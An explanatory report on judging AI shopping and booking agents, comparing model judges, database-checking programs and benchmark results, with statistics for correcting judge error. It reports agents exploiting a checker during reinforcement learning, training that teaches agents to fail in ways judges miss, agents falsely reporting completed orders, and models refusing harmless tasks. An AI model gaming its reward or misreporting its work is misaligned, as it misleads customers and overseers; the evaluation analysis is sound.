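A judge can gather its own evidence if it can use the website after the agent has finished. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of buying a book. The agent has to find the book, place the order and pay, while the judge only has to open the order page and check that the book is there.

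Their judge begins with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that omits most of the agent's reasoning. If that is not enough, it looks at earlier screenshots, and it operates the device only when the recorded evidence does not settle the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of OSWorld tasks as the agent and reached the right verdict on 83.1% as the judge. A judge that passed every run would have been right 55.9% of the time. The judge took 17.4 steps on average, compared with the agent's 28.5, so this checking adds considerably to the cost of training.

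Results on websites are weaker. *VeriCUA* trained a small judge to decide what to inspect and when to stop, while a second model carried out the inspections. The judge's verdicts matched those of the benchmark's programs on 82% of desktop runs but only 63% of 100 difficult web runs. A judge built on *ZeroGUI*'s design, but with a smaller model and a majority vote, matched them on 51% of the web runs. Using the *VeriCUA* judge as the reward for training a desktop agent raised the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in four attempts by 3.21 percentage points, or nine of 280 tasks.

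A judge that inspects a customer's account could also change it by clicking the wrong button, which might cancel an order or place it again. Cui and colleagues limit their judge to read-only actions when it checks the same run several times. A similar limit would make sense for purchases, but the judge would still need access to the account.

### Programs that read the records

The most independent scores come from programs that read stored data. In March 2026, Chae and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rebuild websites, including their databases, from screenshots. For each practice task, a model also wrote a program to check the result. In one task, the agent had to sort apartments in Columbus, Ohio by price and name the first one. The program ran the same search in the database to confirm that the task was possible and to find the name and price that a correct answer had to contain.

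Each copy of a site, including its tasks, took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. At that price, 149 sites cost about $540, almost the same as GPT-4.1's verdicts in one *OpenWebRL* training run. But 39 of 136 sites failed, often because the coding agent had not produced a working start-up script or tasks. Four students reviewed a sample and found that the checking programs were right in only 76% of cases. Most errors arose when resetting a database changed its random contents, and rerunning the programs could detect and fix these errors.

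Chae and colleagues trained agents on runs that passed these checks. On WebArena-Lite, which uses programmed checks and sites the agents had not trained on, Qwen3-4B improved from 7.9% to 13.9% and Llama-3.2-3B from 3.0% to 12.7%. On the benchmark's shopping site, both trained agents completed only about 4% of tasks, almost the same as Qwen3-4B before training. On live websites, where a model judged the results, the two agents improved by 7.3 and 13.2 points.

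They also trained agents repeatedly on a copy of a single site. These agents improved more steadily than agents trained with Zhou and colleagues' method, which uses a model judge. The two methods used different practice tasks as well as different judges, so the more reliable score may not explain all of the difference.

The tools for checking these copies exclude payments. Chae and colleagues argue that moving an agent from a copied website to the real one is easier than moving a robot from simulation to the physical world, provided the copy behaves like the real site. Their argument does not cover steps that the copy leaves out. An agent could learn to fill a basket on the copy and still have no practice with a declined card, a bank's security check or an item that sells out during payment.

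*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared programs and a model judge more directly. Its checks cover 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with an average of 6.9 per task. On 120 completed tasks, people agreed with the programs' verdicts on 113 and with the model judge's on 95. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot can look almost right, but a program that reads the cells finds the mistake.

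The programs needed debugging to become this reliable. Wei and colleagues ran 450 simple tasks and compared the programs' judgments with a model's. The judgments differed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong in 76 of them. Automatic repairs fixed 68 of these and raised the programs' agreement with people from 85% to 94%. This procedure cannot find mistakes that the program and the model share. The researchers also left out 17 tasks that programs could not fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connected the right boxes.

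A reliable program can still reward unfinished work if it gives partial credit, as *OpenComputer* does. GPT-5.4 passed 88.4% of the checks on an average task but fully completed only 68.3% of tasks. On a booking task with seven checks, an agent that did everything except press the final button might get six sevenths of the reward. A program used to train agents on bookings should therefore give no reward if the booking does not exist. Wei and colleagues did not train an agent, so they did not test how partial credit affects training.

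A program can also check the agent's actions instead of the final state. *ARE* (2025), from Meta, simulates phone apps for email, messaging and other everyday tasks. Its checker compares every action that changes data with a list of the actions the task requires. Identifiers must match exactly, and a model compares the wording of messages. On 450 labelled runs, 99% of the runs the checker passed were successes. When the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged the runs on its own, the figure was 53%. The checker also passed 95% of the successful runs.

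People had to write the required actions for every scenario. The checker accepts only one set of changes as correct, so it also fails an agent that sends the right message through a different app. The researchers saw agents exploit the checker during reinforcement learning, so they added another check on whether the agents' messages made sense.

### What evidence does a live purchase leave?

A real purchase leaves records that the agent did not write and the customer can see, such as the order page in the example from Cui and colleagues. The following comparison with emails and card records is inferred from how shops handle orders, not from training experiments.

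| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Order number on the final page | The site displayed a confirmation | Whether the number belongs to this order and the shop accepted it |
| Order page in the customer's account | The shop has a record with items, price and address | Whether the order meets the request and will go through |
| Confirmation email | The shop sent a message through a separate channel | Whether it accepted the order or only received it |
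| Card record | The shop requested or took a payment | Which item, size or delivery address the payment was for |

The order page is usually the most useful of these because it can show that an order exists and what it contains. A checker should load the page again after the run and compare it with the orders that existed before. Otherwise an old order for the same item could count as a new success, or a duplicate purchase could go unnoticed. An order number reported by the agent is much weaker evidence, since the agent could misread it or make it up.

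Emails and card records work better as supporting evidence than as proof. A late email does not mean that the order failed, and a shop may not take payment until dispatch. A pending charge can also disappear if the shop later cancels the order. Many restaurant bookings involve no payment, so a missing card record doesn't show whether the table was booked.

These records also have to stay outside the agent's control. If the agent can send messages from the inbox that the checker reads, an email with the right subject line is poor evidence. The checker should confirm that the message came from the shop and check its order number against the shop account.

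Even strong evidence that an order exists does not show that it is the right order. If a user asks for black running shoes in size 42 and the agent buys size 43, the order page, email and card record can all be genuine. A check must also compare the order with the request. A program or model can do this well for simple details such as the size or delivery date. It is harder when the user asked for "a good present for my father", because the order page does not show whether the choice was sensible.

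Suppose that 60 of 100 purchase attempts fail, with no order placed in 45 cases and the wrong item bought in 15. A perfect check of the order page rejects all 45 claims of an order that doesn't exist. If the judge that compares the item with the request misses a fifth of the wrong purchases, three failures still pass. That is far fewer than would pass with a judge that accepts many of the 45 because the agent sounded confident. But if training teaches the agent to exploit the remaining errors, it will learn to buy wrong items that look right, and the user will pay for them.

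Cost also limits how often developers can use live evidence. A training run the size of *OpenWebRL*'s would involve tens of thousands of real orders, too many to be practical. Developers could instead train on copied sites and place a few real orders to check that the skills carry over. They would need to budget for cancellations and returns, and get the shops' permission where possible. Checking purchases that customers have already requested adds much less cost, because those orders would be placed anyway, but it requires the customer's consent to read their account or inbox.

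## What have tests of agent purchases and bookings found?

Published success rates for agents that shop or make bookings range from 3% to 100%, but both the agents and the tests differ. Some tests checked only whether the agent chose a suitable product, and others only whether it could fill in a booking form. None followed an order until the goods arrived, or a booking until the restaurant seated the guests.

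### Where an order can go wrong

An order has four stages, and each has its own typical mistakes.

| Stage | Buying running shoes | Booking a restaurant table |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | The agent never asks for the user's size | The agent never asks whether the user wants to sit outdoors |
| Choosing the item | It picks size 43 although the user said 42 | It picks a branch of the restaurant in another city |
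| Checkout | It stops on the payment page | It never presses the final button |
| What arrives or is honoured | The shop cancels the order or sends the wrong pair | The restaurant has no table when the guests turn up |

A test of one stage usually overstates how often an agent gets whole orders right. If an agent handled each of four stages correctly 90% of the time, and mistakes at one stage did not affect the others, only 66% of its orders would be right.

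### Visa's test of 22 models

The most recent test is the Agentic Commerce Benchmark, which the payments company Visa (2026) published on 5 November. It covers understanding the request and choosing the item. Visa tested each of 22 models from 12 developers on 15 shopping scenarios, three times per scenario, for a total of 990 runs.

*AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a scenario in which a second AI agent plays a customer who wants a new television. The customer mentions a brand that a relative recommended and a membership with an outside supplier, but leaves out other details. The model being tested has to ask about the budget, the video formats the television must support and the customer's gaming needs.

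A run passes only if the model uncovers every requirement and then makes the right buying decision. If no product fits, the right decision is not to buy.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 57.2% |
| Pass rate of the best models | 82.2% |
| Pass rate of the worst model | 28.9% |
| Cases in which a model passed all three attempts at a scenario | 34.2% |
| Failed runs that ended in a purchase | 54% |
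| Pass rate of the five models that uncovered the most requirements | 70.2% |
| Pass rate of the five models that uncovered the fewest | 44.4% |
| Pass rate of the five most expensive models | 67.1% |
| Pass rate of the five cheapest models | 50.2% |

Each model had 45 runs, and the best score was 37 passes and the worst 13. Visa did not name the models in its announcement. According to Roberts, a Gemini model from Google and a model from Meta shared first place, a Claude model came third with 76%, and an OpenAI model came sixth with 64%. Roberts says the leaders made a successful purchase 82% of the time, but their passes can also include correct decisions not to buy.

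The models were inconsistent. About 40% of passed runs were in scenarios that the same model failed on at least one other attempt. A customer who gave the same model the same request twice could get a good recommendation the first time and a bad one the second.

Pass rates were higher when models asked more questions, partly because the test's rules prevent a model that misses a requirement from passing. Visa set this rule to exclude lucky guesses, but it also means a run can fail even if the chosen television would have suited the customer perfectly. The 42.8% failure rate therefore does not measure how many customers would have ended up with the wrong product.

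Visa has not yet tested checkout, payment or order placement, though it plans to. In this benchmark, a "purchase" is the model's decision to buy, so the benchmark cannot detect false successes like those Advani counted in airline and retail service tasks. It also compares finished models without examining how their developers trained them, so the results do not show that self-training caused the mistakes.

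Visa has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells services for agent payments, which its announcement presents as a remedy for errors and low trust. In Visa's own survey, 23% of US consumers trusted AI to handle payments for them, and 61% did if Visa secured the transaction. Poor scores strengthen the case for these services, although a secure payment would not stop a model from choosing the wrong television. Visa would also benefit if people shopped through agents more often, and it describes the best scores as promising. It has published a white paper and replays of the runs, so outsiders can check at least some of the verdicts.

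### How many of the purchases had failed the test?

The 54% figure is the share of failed runs that ended in a purchase, not the chance that a purchase goes wrong. Since 42.8% of runs failed, about 23% of all runs (0.428 × 0.54) failed and ended in a purchase.

| Outcome | Share of all runs |
|---|---|
| Passed, with a suitable purchase or a correct decision not to buy | 57.2% |
| Failed and ended in a purchase | 23.1% |
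| Failed without a purchase | 19.7% |

Someone whose agent has just bought something needs a different figure, the share of purchases that came from failed runs. Visa's announcement does not say how many passed runs ended in a purchase. If all of them did, purchases made up 80.3% of runs, and the share that failed was

$$\frac{0.231}{0.231 + 0.572} \approx 0.29.$$

This is the lowest the share can be. It would be higher if the model rightly bought nothing in some of the passed runs, because there would be fewer good purchases and just as many failed ones. If a fifth of the passed runs had ended that way, for example, about 34% of purchases would have come from failed runs.

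Visa's figures had changed slightly when it presented the benchmark in Taiwan a week later, 蘇 (2026) reported in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*. The pass rate was 56.6%, models passed all three attempts in 33% of cases, and 53% of failed runs ended in a purchase. By these figures, at least about 29% of purchases still came from failed runs.

### Unit prices and difficult searches

A model can correctly identify what the customer wants and still choose badly because it never looked up the relevant facts. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University studied this with unit prices, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*. If a 250-gram bag of coffee costs $6 and a 1-kilogram bag costs $18, the larger bag costs less per kilogram, but a shopper has to check the weight as well as the price to find this out.

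Wadi and Ma had eight language models choose between coffee products in a simulated shop. The models had to request each piece of information separately, including the package weight, the dollars in the price, and the cents. In some sessions, each request had a simulated cost of $10. The table shows how often the models chose the product with the lowest unit price, averaged across all eight.

| Instruction | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
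|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Explicit goal of the lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and inspection took extra effort, the models often skipped the weight and the cents. Splitting the price into two fields is artificial, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with a single price field. Models could still leave out the weight.

The 29% is not simply an error rate, because a model with a vague goal could reasonably decide not to spend $10 on inspection to save a dollar or two on coffee. The more useful result is that a precise instruction kept most choices correct even when inspection was costly. Asking for "the cheapest coffee per kilogram" gives the agent a reason to check the weight, while asking for "good-value coffee" may not. The study covers the choice of item and has some bearing on how an agent interprets the request, but no customer bought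 anything in it.

Real product searches can be much harder. *ShoppingComp* (2025) used 145 tasks, built by 35 experts, that required agents to find real products meeting many conditions at once. GPT-5.2 scored 17.76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.82%. The experts deliberately wrote difficult searches, so these scores are weak evidence of how well an agent would order a named pair of shoes.

### Getting through checkout

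*WebMall* (2025) is a benchmark of simulated shops. In its end-to-end tasks, an agent compares offers from several shops, selects one, puts it in the cart and completes the purchase.

Filling in forms may be the easy part of a purchase or booking for an agent. *FP-Agent* (2026) studied how browsing agents behave differently from people, using purpose-built pages. The flight-booking page had date pickers, drop-down menus and several steps, and the shopping page had a search box, filters and a cart. Every agent completed every task, usually within three minutes. The pages had none of a real shop's security checks and no stock that could sell out, so the result mainly shows that the agents could type, click and scroll.

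Agents did much worse on live websites. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested them on 153 everyday tasks on 144 sites, including purchases, appointments and job applications. For each task, a person first completed the process and identified the final request the browser sends to the site, such as the one that places an order. When an agent triggered the same request, a program recorded its contents and blocked it, so the agent went through the real checkout without placing an order.

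The recorded request is good evidence of what the agent would have ordered because it contains the values the shop would have received. It does not show whether the shop would have accepted the order or delivered the right item.

| Model | All 153 tasks | Travel tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 30.8% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 30.8% |
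| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 0% |

The travel figures are consistent with a set of only 13 tasks, of which the best agents completed four. No category consists only of purchases or only of bookings, so the table gives no success rate for either.

A low score also does not mean that the agents placed wrong orders. Many runs failed because the site's bot defences blocked the agent, the model refused a harmless task, or the agent stopped before the last step. These failures would have left the user with no order, which is less harmful than a wrong one if the agent tells the user that it did not complete the order. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of shops, notes that failures on live sites mix the agent's limits with the site's restrictions.

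The judge in *ClawBench* was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the most successful agent. The judge compared each run with the human example and the recorded request. A human reviewer checked all 153 runs by that agent and agreed with 143 of the verdicts. The published rates imply that the judge passed four of the 100 runs that the reviewer counted as failures and rejected six of the 53 successes. The judge was therefore not especially lenient towards an agent built on the same model.

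The check on GPT-5.4 went much worse, although the judge and the reviewer agreed on 85% of its runs. The judge passed 10 runs, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23. Unless one of the published figures is wrong, the judge passed none of the runs that the reviewer passed. A judge that rejected every run would have agreed with the reviewer on 91.5% of them.

### Who judged Agent Q's restaurant bookings?

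The best-known success rate for bookings is much higher and much older. In August 2024, *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers from the company MultiOn and Stanford University, reported that training raised an agent's success rate in booking tables on OpenTable from 18.6% to 81.7%. When the agent also searched through possible actions during the test, the rate reached 95.4%. The agent used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and received requests such as a table for four at a named restaurant at 7:00 pm on a given date. Since the requests contained most of the details, the test mainly covers finding the restaurant and completing the booking form.

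The agent first learned to imitate 600 runs that had counted as successes. It then explored the site by proposing several actions on each page, and a frozen copy of the starting model ranked them by how useful they seemed. This ranking is the self-critique in the method. At the end of each run, a different model, GPT-4-V, decided whether the booking had succeeded. Putta and colleagues combined the two kinds of feedback into a value for each action:

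$$Q = \alpha\,\tilde Q + (1-\alpha)\,\hat Q.$$

Here $\tilde Q$ is the average outcome of the runs that included the action, $\hat Q$ comes from the self-critique, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. Training then made the agent more likely to choose higher-valued actions over lower-valued ones.

| Agent | Reported success on OpenTable |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct before training | 18.6% |
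| GPT-4o without training on the task | 62.6% |
| Llama after imitating 600 successful runs | 67.2% |
| After further training on better and worse whole runs | 71.8% |
| After training on individual actions, without self-critique | 75.2% |
| Full Agent Q | 81.7% |
| Full Agent Q with search during the test | 95.4% |

Imitating the 600 runs accounts for 48.6 of the 63.1 points gained through training, and self-critique accounts for only 6.5.

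GPT-4-V read a short history of the actions and the final screenshot, and checked four conditions:

- the agent set the right date and time
- it set the right party size
- it entered the user's details correctly
- it clicked the button to complete the reservation.

The last condition requires only a click, so a run could meet all four conditions even if another diner had just taken the table and the site refused the booking. The paper describes no check of OpenTable's records and no separate judge for the final test. The reported rates are therefore apparent success rates, scored by the same judge that supplied the training reward.

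Putta and colleagues compared GPT-4-V's verdicts with human ones and found that it judged runs more accurately than a Llama model without access to screenshots. They do not report how often GPT-4-V was wrong. The 600 runs were training data, and they do not state how many bookings they tested.

The same paper includes a test in WebShop, the simulated shop, scored independently by a program that checks whether the agent found exactly the right product. Training on individual actions with self-critique improved success there by 0.9 points over training on whole runs, compared with 9.9 points on OpenTable. Putta and colleagues attribute the larger gain to OpenTable's longer tasks, which took 13.9 steps on average, compared with 6.8 in WebShop. That is plausible, because feedback on each step matters more in longer runs. The two tests also used different starting models, and the published results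 cannot rule out that a lenient judge contributed to the gap.

The 95.4% figure relies on search, in which the agent tries several routes through the site and goes back when one looks poor. Putta and colleagues warn that some online actions are hard to reverse. When buying or booking for a real customer, an agent that kept exploring after pressing the final button could place more than one order.

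Agent Q shows that an agent can train itself to a much higher score on a restaurant booking task, but not how many of the bookings were real or whether self-training made false bookings more common.

### What happens after the order?

Rates of returns, payment disputes and cancellations would show what happened to real orders, but a news search in early December 2026 found none published for orders placed by agents. It also found no success rate for completed purchases or bookings from a company that sells such an agent in 2026, although some may exist. Visa describes its system for agent payments in Europe as working in live environments. This is evidence that such payments can go through, but it does not show how often customers get the right thing.

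Merchants may lack the data to calculate these rates. To work out how often customers return goods that an agent bought, a shop must know which orders came from agents. PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* (October 2026) surveyed 60 US merchants with annual revenue between $50 million and $1 billion. None of those selling through their own site or app could consistently trace visits from AI tools to completed purchases. About half could identify some of the visits, 37% lost track of them before the purchase, and 12% could not tell agents from people.

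A second survey, commissioned by a Visa company, had a somewhat better result. PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail’s Next Agentic Commerce Advantage* reports that 23% of merchants could clearly identify both visits and purchases driven by AI. The two results need not conflict, because clearly identifying such purchases is a lower standard than consistently tracing every visit to a sale.

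Platforms that process orders for many shops may be better placed to publish figures. PYMNTS reported in *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) that on 25 November 2026 Shopify began giving merchants more evidence to contest chargebacks (card payments that a bank reverses after the customer disputes them) on agent orders. Shopify must be able to recognise at least some agent orders to offer this evidence, so it could in principle count how many of them are disputed.

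Even a published dispute rate would miss many mistakes. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, from October 2026, reports that several large banks, including Bank of America and Capital One, have warned that customers may have to pay if an agent they authorised misunderstands them. A customer who receives the wrong shoes might therefore have no grounds to dispute the charge. Return rates are also an imperfect measure, because people return shoes that match their request and keep wrong ones that aren't worth sending back. A shop would need to compare agent orders with orders that customers placed themselves for the same products.

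## What can an error rate for completed purchases and bookings truthfully say?

If a company advertises that "our agent completes 95% of bookings correctly", the agent could still fail a quarter of the requests it receives, depending on which bookings the company counted. The claim's reliability also depends on who checked the bookings and how many they checked.

### Errors per attempt, per order and per report

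The following figures are invented. An agent receives 1,000 requests for a restaurant table.

| What happened | What the agent reported | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| It made the right booking | Done | 760 |
| It booked the wrong date, time or branch | Done | 40 |
| It made no booking | Done | 80 |
| It made no booking | Could not finish | 120 |

These runs give three different error rates.

| Rate | Calculation | Error rate | Success rate to advertise |
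|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per attempt | 240 of 1,000 | 24% | 76% |
| Errors per order placed | 40 of 800 | 5% | 95% |
| Errors among orders reported as done | 120 of 880 | 14% | 86% |

The company gets 95% by counting only the bookings that exist. This leaves out the 80 customers who were told they had a table when they didn't.

A customer who has just read "your table is booked" mostly needs the error rate among orders reported as done, because it gives the chance that the message is wrong. The error rate per attempt includes the 120 failures the agent reported, which waste some time but don't leave the customer relying on a booking that doesn't exist. The error rate per order placed matters more to a shop or restaurant, which never sees the orders that failed to arrive.

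An agent could achieve a low error rate among the orders it reports as complete by giving up on every difficult request. The company should therefore also state what share of requests ended in a report of success, here 88%. It should also count bookings that the agent made but reported as failed, because the customer may then book again and end up with two tables.

The rates also differ widely in real tests. In Visa's benchmark, 42.8% of attempts failed, and at least about 29% of purchases came from failed runs. In the airline simulation that Advani studied, 22% of runs failed. If the agents reported every success, about 11% of their success reports were false.

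### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

A company that uses a model to judge its bookings has an apparent success rate, not a true one. Medicine has the same problem with screening tests that sometimes give the wrong result. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction described earlier. With the judge's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR), it is

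$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{apparent rate} - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}.$$

Suppose the company uses the older WebVoyager judge, running on GPT-4o, and it passes 70% of runs. The company has not measured the judge's error rates, so it takes them from the two sets of labelled runs that Rosset and colleagues published.

| Source of the error rates | FPR | FNR | Corrected success rate | Approximate 95% interval |
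|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 runs labelled through Browserbase | 60% | 12% | 36% | 6% to 79% |
| 140 runs labelled at Microsoft | 45% | 24% | 81% | 57% to 100% |

A score of 70% could therefore mean that the agent succeeds about a third or about four fifths of the time. Both sets contain runs by the same agent, Fara-7B, but their tasks and annotators differ.

The correction can raise or lower a score. Lee and colleagues show that a judge's score is accurate at only one true success rate, FPR/(FPR + FNR). The score is too high when the true rate is below this value and too low when it is above. This value is 83% with the Browserbase error rates and 65% with the Microsoft ones.

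The intervals in the table come from Lee and colleagues' formula, using the numbers of successes and failures implied by the published rates. They are wide even though the calculation treats the company's 70% as exact, which assumes that it judged a very large number of runs. This is because the labelled sets are small and the correction divides by 0.28 or 0.31, which more than triples any error in the apparent rate. The intervals overlap, so chance could account for some of the difference between 36% and 81%.

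Borrowing an error rate becomes riskier when the agent is also different. Rosset and colleagues compared each benchmark's own judge with their Universal Verifier on runs by two agents.

| Benchmark | Failed Fara-7B runs that the benchmark's judge passed | Failed GPT-5 runs that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 60% | 72% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 23% | 49% |
| WebTailBench | 25% | 49% |

"Failed" here means the Universal Verifier rejected the run. The verifier rejects some real successes, so these rates may be too high. But on all three benchmarks, the judge passed a larger share of the stronger agent's failures.

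If the company borrowed the GPT-5 rates for WebVoyager (an FPR of 72% and an FNR of 2%), its corrected success rate would be −8%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, a calculator for disease surveys, notes that a result below zero or above one doesn't fit the assumed error rates. The mistake is easy to see when the result is impossible, but 36% and 81% both look reasonable, and the calculation doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

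Checking that two agents have similar error rates may not be enough either. In a mathematics test by Fiedler, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, and chance could explain the difference in the judge's overall quality on the two models. Yet when Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both, Gemma appeared 8.9 points worse, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The company therefore can't support its claim with borrowed error rates and has to check some of its own agent's bookings.

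### What the company gains from its own labels

Suppose the judge scores 10,000 runs and passes 70% of them. The company draws 400 at random and looks up each booking in the site's records. The judge passed 280 of the 400, but only 200 had succeeded. It had passed 100 failed runs and rejected 20 successful ones.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the two sources by subtracting the judge's average error on the labelled set from its average score on the large set. Here the judge overstated success by 20 points on the 400 checked runs, so the estimate for all the runs is 70% minus 20 points, or 50%. The judge doesn't have to be accurate, but the confidence interval is narrower when it is.

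*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is poor, the method relies mostly on the human or database checks. In this example, every method estimates 50%, but with different margins of error.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Use only the 400 checked runs | ±4.9 points |
| Correct the judge's score with Rogan and Gladen's formula | ±10.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.1 points |
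| *PPI++* | ±4.4 points |

The 10,000 verdicts add very little because this judge is wrong on 30% of runs. If it were wrong on only 5%, prediction-powered inference would give a margin of about 2.4 points.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction. Lee and colleagues still prefer the correction because it can work when the labelled runs contain a different share of successes from the test runs, which biases prediction-powered inference. A company that draws its labelled runs at random from the test avoids this problem, so it has little reason to accept the correction's wider interval. Using *PPI++* wouldn't solve the problem of relying on another model's labels, because Fiedler shows that the method then turns into Rogan and Gladen's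 formula.

For a very reliable agent, the judge may not be worth using. Lee and colleagues derived a formula for when their correction is better than using the human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures must be right at least 85% of the time if the agent succeeds half the time, which is the most favourable case, and about 96% of the time if the agent succeeds 95% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough for the correction to help, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

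### Why the training judge should not certify the result

Error rates measured before self-training may not hold afterwards, because training can teach the agent to fail in ways that the judge passes. The judge's score can then be too high even after correction.

Developers can also introduce this bias without further training. If they save 20 versions of an agent and release the highest-scoring one, they may choose the version whose failures the judge is most likely to miss.

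Angelopoulos and colleagues' method requires a judge that is independent of the labelled data. If a company tunes its judge on the 400 checked runs, the judge will make unusually few mistakes on them, and the correction will be too small. The company could still use the training judge if it drew and checked a new random sample of the final agent's runs. The validity of the result would then depend on the records, and the judge would only help to narrow the interval. After drift, it may not narrow the interval much, because its verdicts are a weaker indicator of which bookings exist.

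### How many orders are enough?

An error rate measured on only a few orders is uncertain, even if every order is checked correctly. The best models in Visa's benchmark passed 37 of 45 runs, or 82%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 69% to 91%. An agent that gets 95 of 100 bookings right has an interval of about 89% to 98%, so that result can't show that its true success rate is at least 95%.

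Visa's interval should be wider, because the 45 runs are three attempts at each of 15 scenarios, and a model that misunderstands a scenario once is likely to do so again. Across all models, 57.2% of runs passed. If every run had the same independent chance of passing, a model would pass all three attempts at a scenario about 19% of the time, but Visa found 34.2%. Part of that gap arises because some models are better than others. If the correlation between attempts at the same scenario were 0.5, the 45 runs would provide about as much information as 23 independent ones, and the interval would be about 62% to 93%. The highest of 22 scores is also probably due in part to luck.

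A test without errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent orders is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence:

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 45 orders without an error, the true error rate could still be more than 6%. To claim a rate below 1%, the company needs about 300 orders without an error, and each error it finds raises the number of orders it needs.

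| Errors found | Orders needed to claim an error rate below 5% | Orders needed to claim an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

The company has to choose the number of orders before the test starts, because if it keeps testing until it gets 300 faultless orders in a row, it will eventually succeed even if the error rate is well above 1%. The orders also need to be independent. Three hundred bookings at different restaurants on one reservation site are a weaker test than 300 independent orders, because one misleading page could affect them all.

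A judge makes it easy to score more runs, but this doesn't always make it easier to show that an agent's failure rate is below a chosen limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this claim that combines a large set of judged runs with a small set of human labels. The test starts with a threshold, which is the number of runs the judge would be expected to reject if the agent's failure rate were exactly at the limit. It then lowers the threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and the agent passes only if the judge rejects fewer runs than the lowered threshold.

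Suppose the limit on the error rate is 5%, and the judge accepts 20% of failures (its FPR) and rejects 10% of successes (its FNR). If the agent's error rate were exactly 5%, the judge would reject 13.5% of all runs. If the company judges 10,000 runs and has labels for 100 successes and 100 failures, Feng and colleagues' formula lowers the threshold for the judge's rejection rate to about 8.8%. But this judge rejects about 10% of successful runs, so even a perfect agent would usually fail the test. Checking 59 bookings against the site's records and finding no errors would support the claim that the error rate is below 5% with far less work.

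### Retries, chosen sites, new versions and costly errors

A company can raise its agent's success rate by allowing several attempts at each task. An agent that succeeds on 63% of attempts would complete 95% of tasks within three tries if the attempts were independent. Attempts at the same task are often correlated, so retries help less. They also work only if the agent notices its failures. An agent that reports a false success has no reason to retry, and one that misses a real confirmation may place the order twice.

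The choice of test sites can matter just as much. Suppose an agent gets 99% of bookings right on sites its developer has worked with closely and 70% on other sites. If 86% of the test bookings come from the familiar sites, the average is 95%. That average is of little use to someone who needs to book on one of the other sites.

Leaving out runs has a similar effect. Rosset and colleagues scored the agent built on GPT-5 on 276 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks, and the Universal Verifier gave it a success rate of 48.6%. Counting the other 24 tasks as failures would lower the rate to about 45%. A company can have good reasons to exclude a run, such as a website that was down for everyone, but it should set its rule for exclusions before it sees the results.

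Each figure also applies to one version of the agent at one time. A new model, a different prompt or a redesigned checkout page can change the error rate. Even a benchmark's published results can change, as Visa's pass rate did between its first announcement and the figures 蘇 reported a week later. A claim therefore needs a date and a version number for both the agent and the test.

An error rate also counts every mistake equally, however much it costs. Suppose one agent makes five errors in 100 orders, each costing the customer $10, while another makes one error in 100 orders but loses $600 by booking a non-refundable flight for the wrong day. The second agent has the lower error rate, but its mistakes cost 12 times as much. Even after 300 orders without a mistake, the true rate of $600 mistakes could still be almost 1%, an average loss of nearly $6 per order. A company should report expensive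 mistakes separately and test for them with more orders.

### What must a claim state?

Fiedler's checklist for results scored by a model asks for the exact quantity measured, any correction, the source of the labels, the judge's error rates and the reasons for uncertainty. It also advises making a weaker claim when the judge is unreliable, instead of choosing whichever correction gives the best result. A claim about purchases or bookings needs some further details:

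- the number of requests, orders placed and orders that the agent reported as done, and which of these the percentage refers to
- what counts as correct, including whether a near match or a correct decision not to buy counts
- who or what checked the orders, and whether that judge or a related one played any part in training or in choosing the version
- if a model judged the orders, its false positive and false negative rates on this agent's runs, with the number of labelled runs
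- the interval, and whether it allows for repeated tasks or sites
- how the company chose the tasks and sites, and which runs it left out
- the number of attempts per task, and any help from people
- the version of the agent and the dates of the test
- the number of errors of each kind, with expensive ones listed separately

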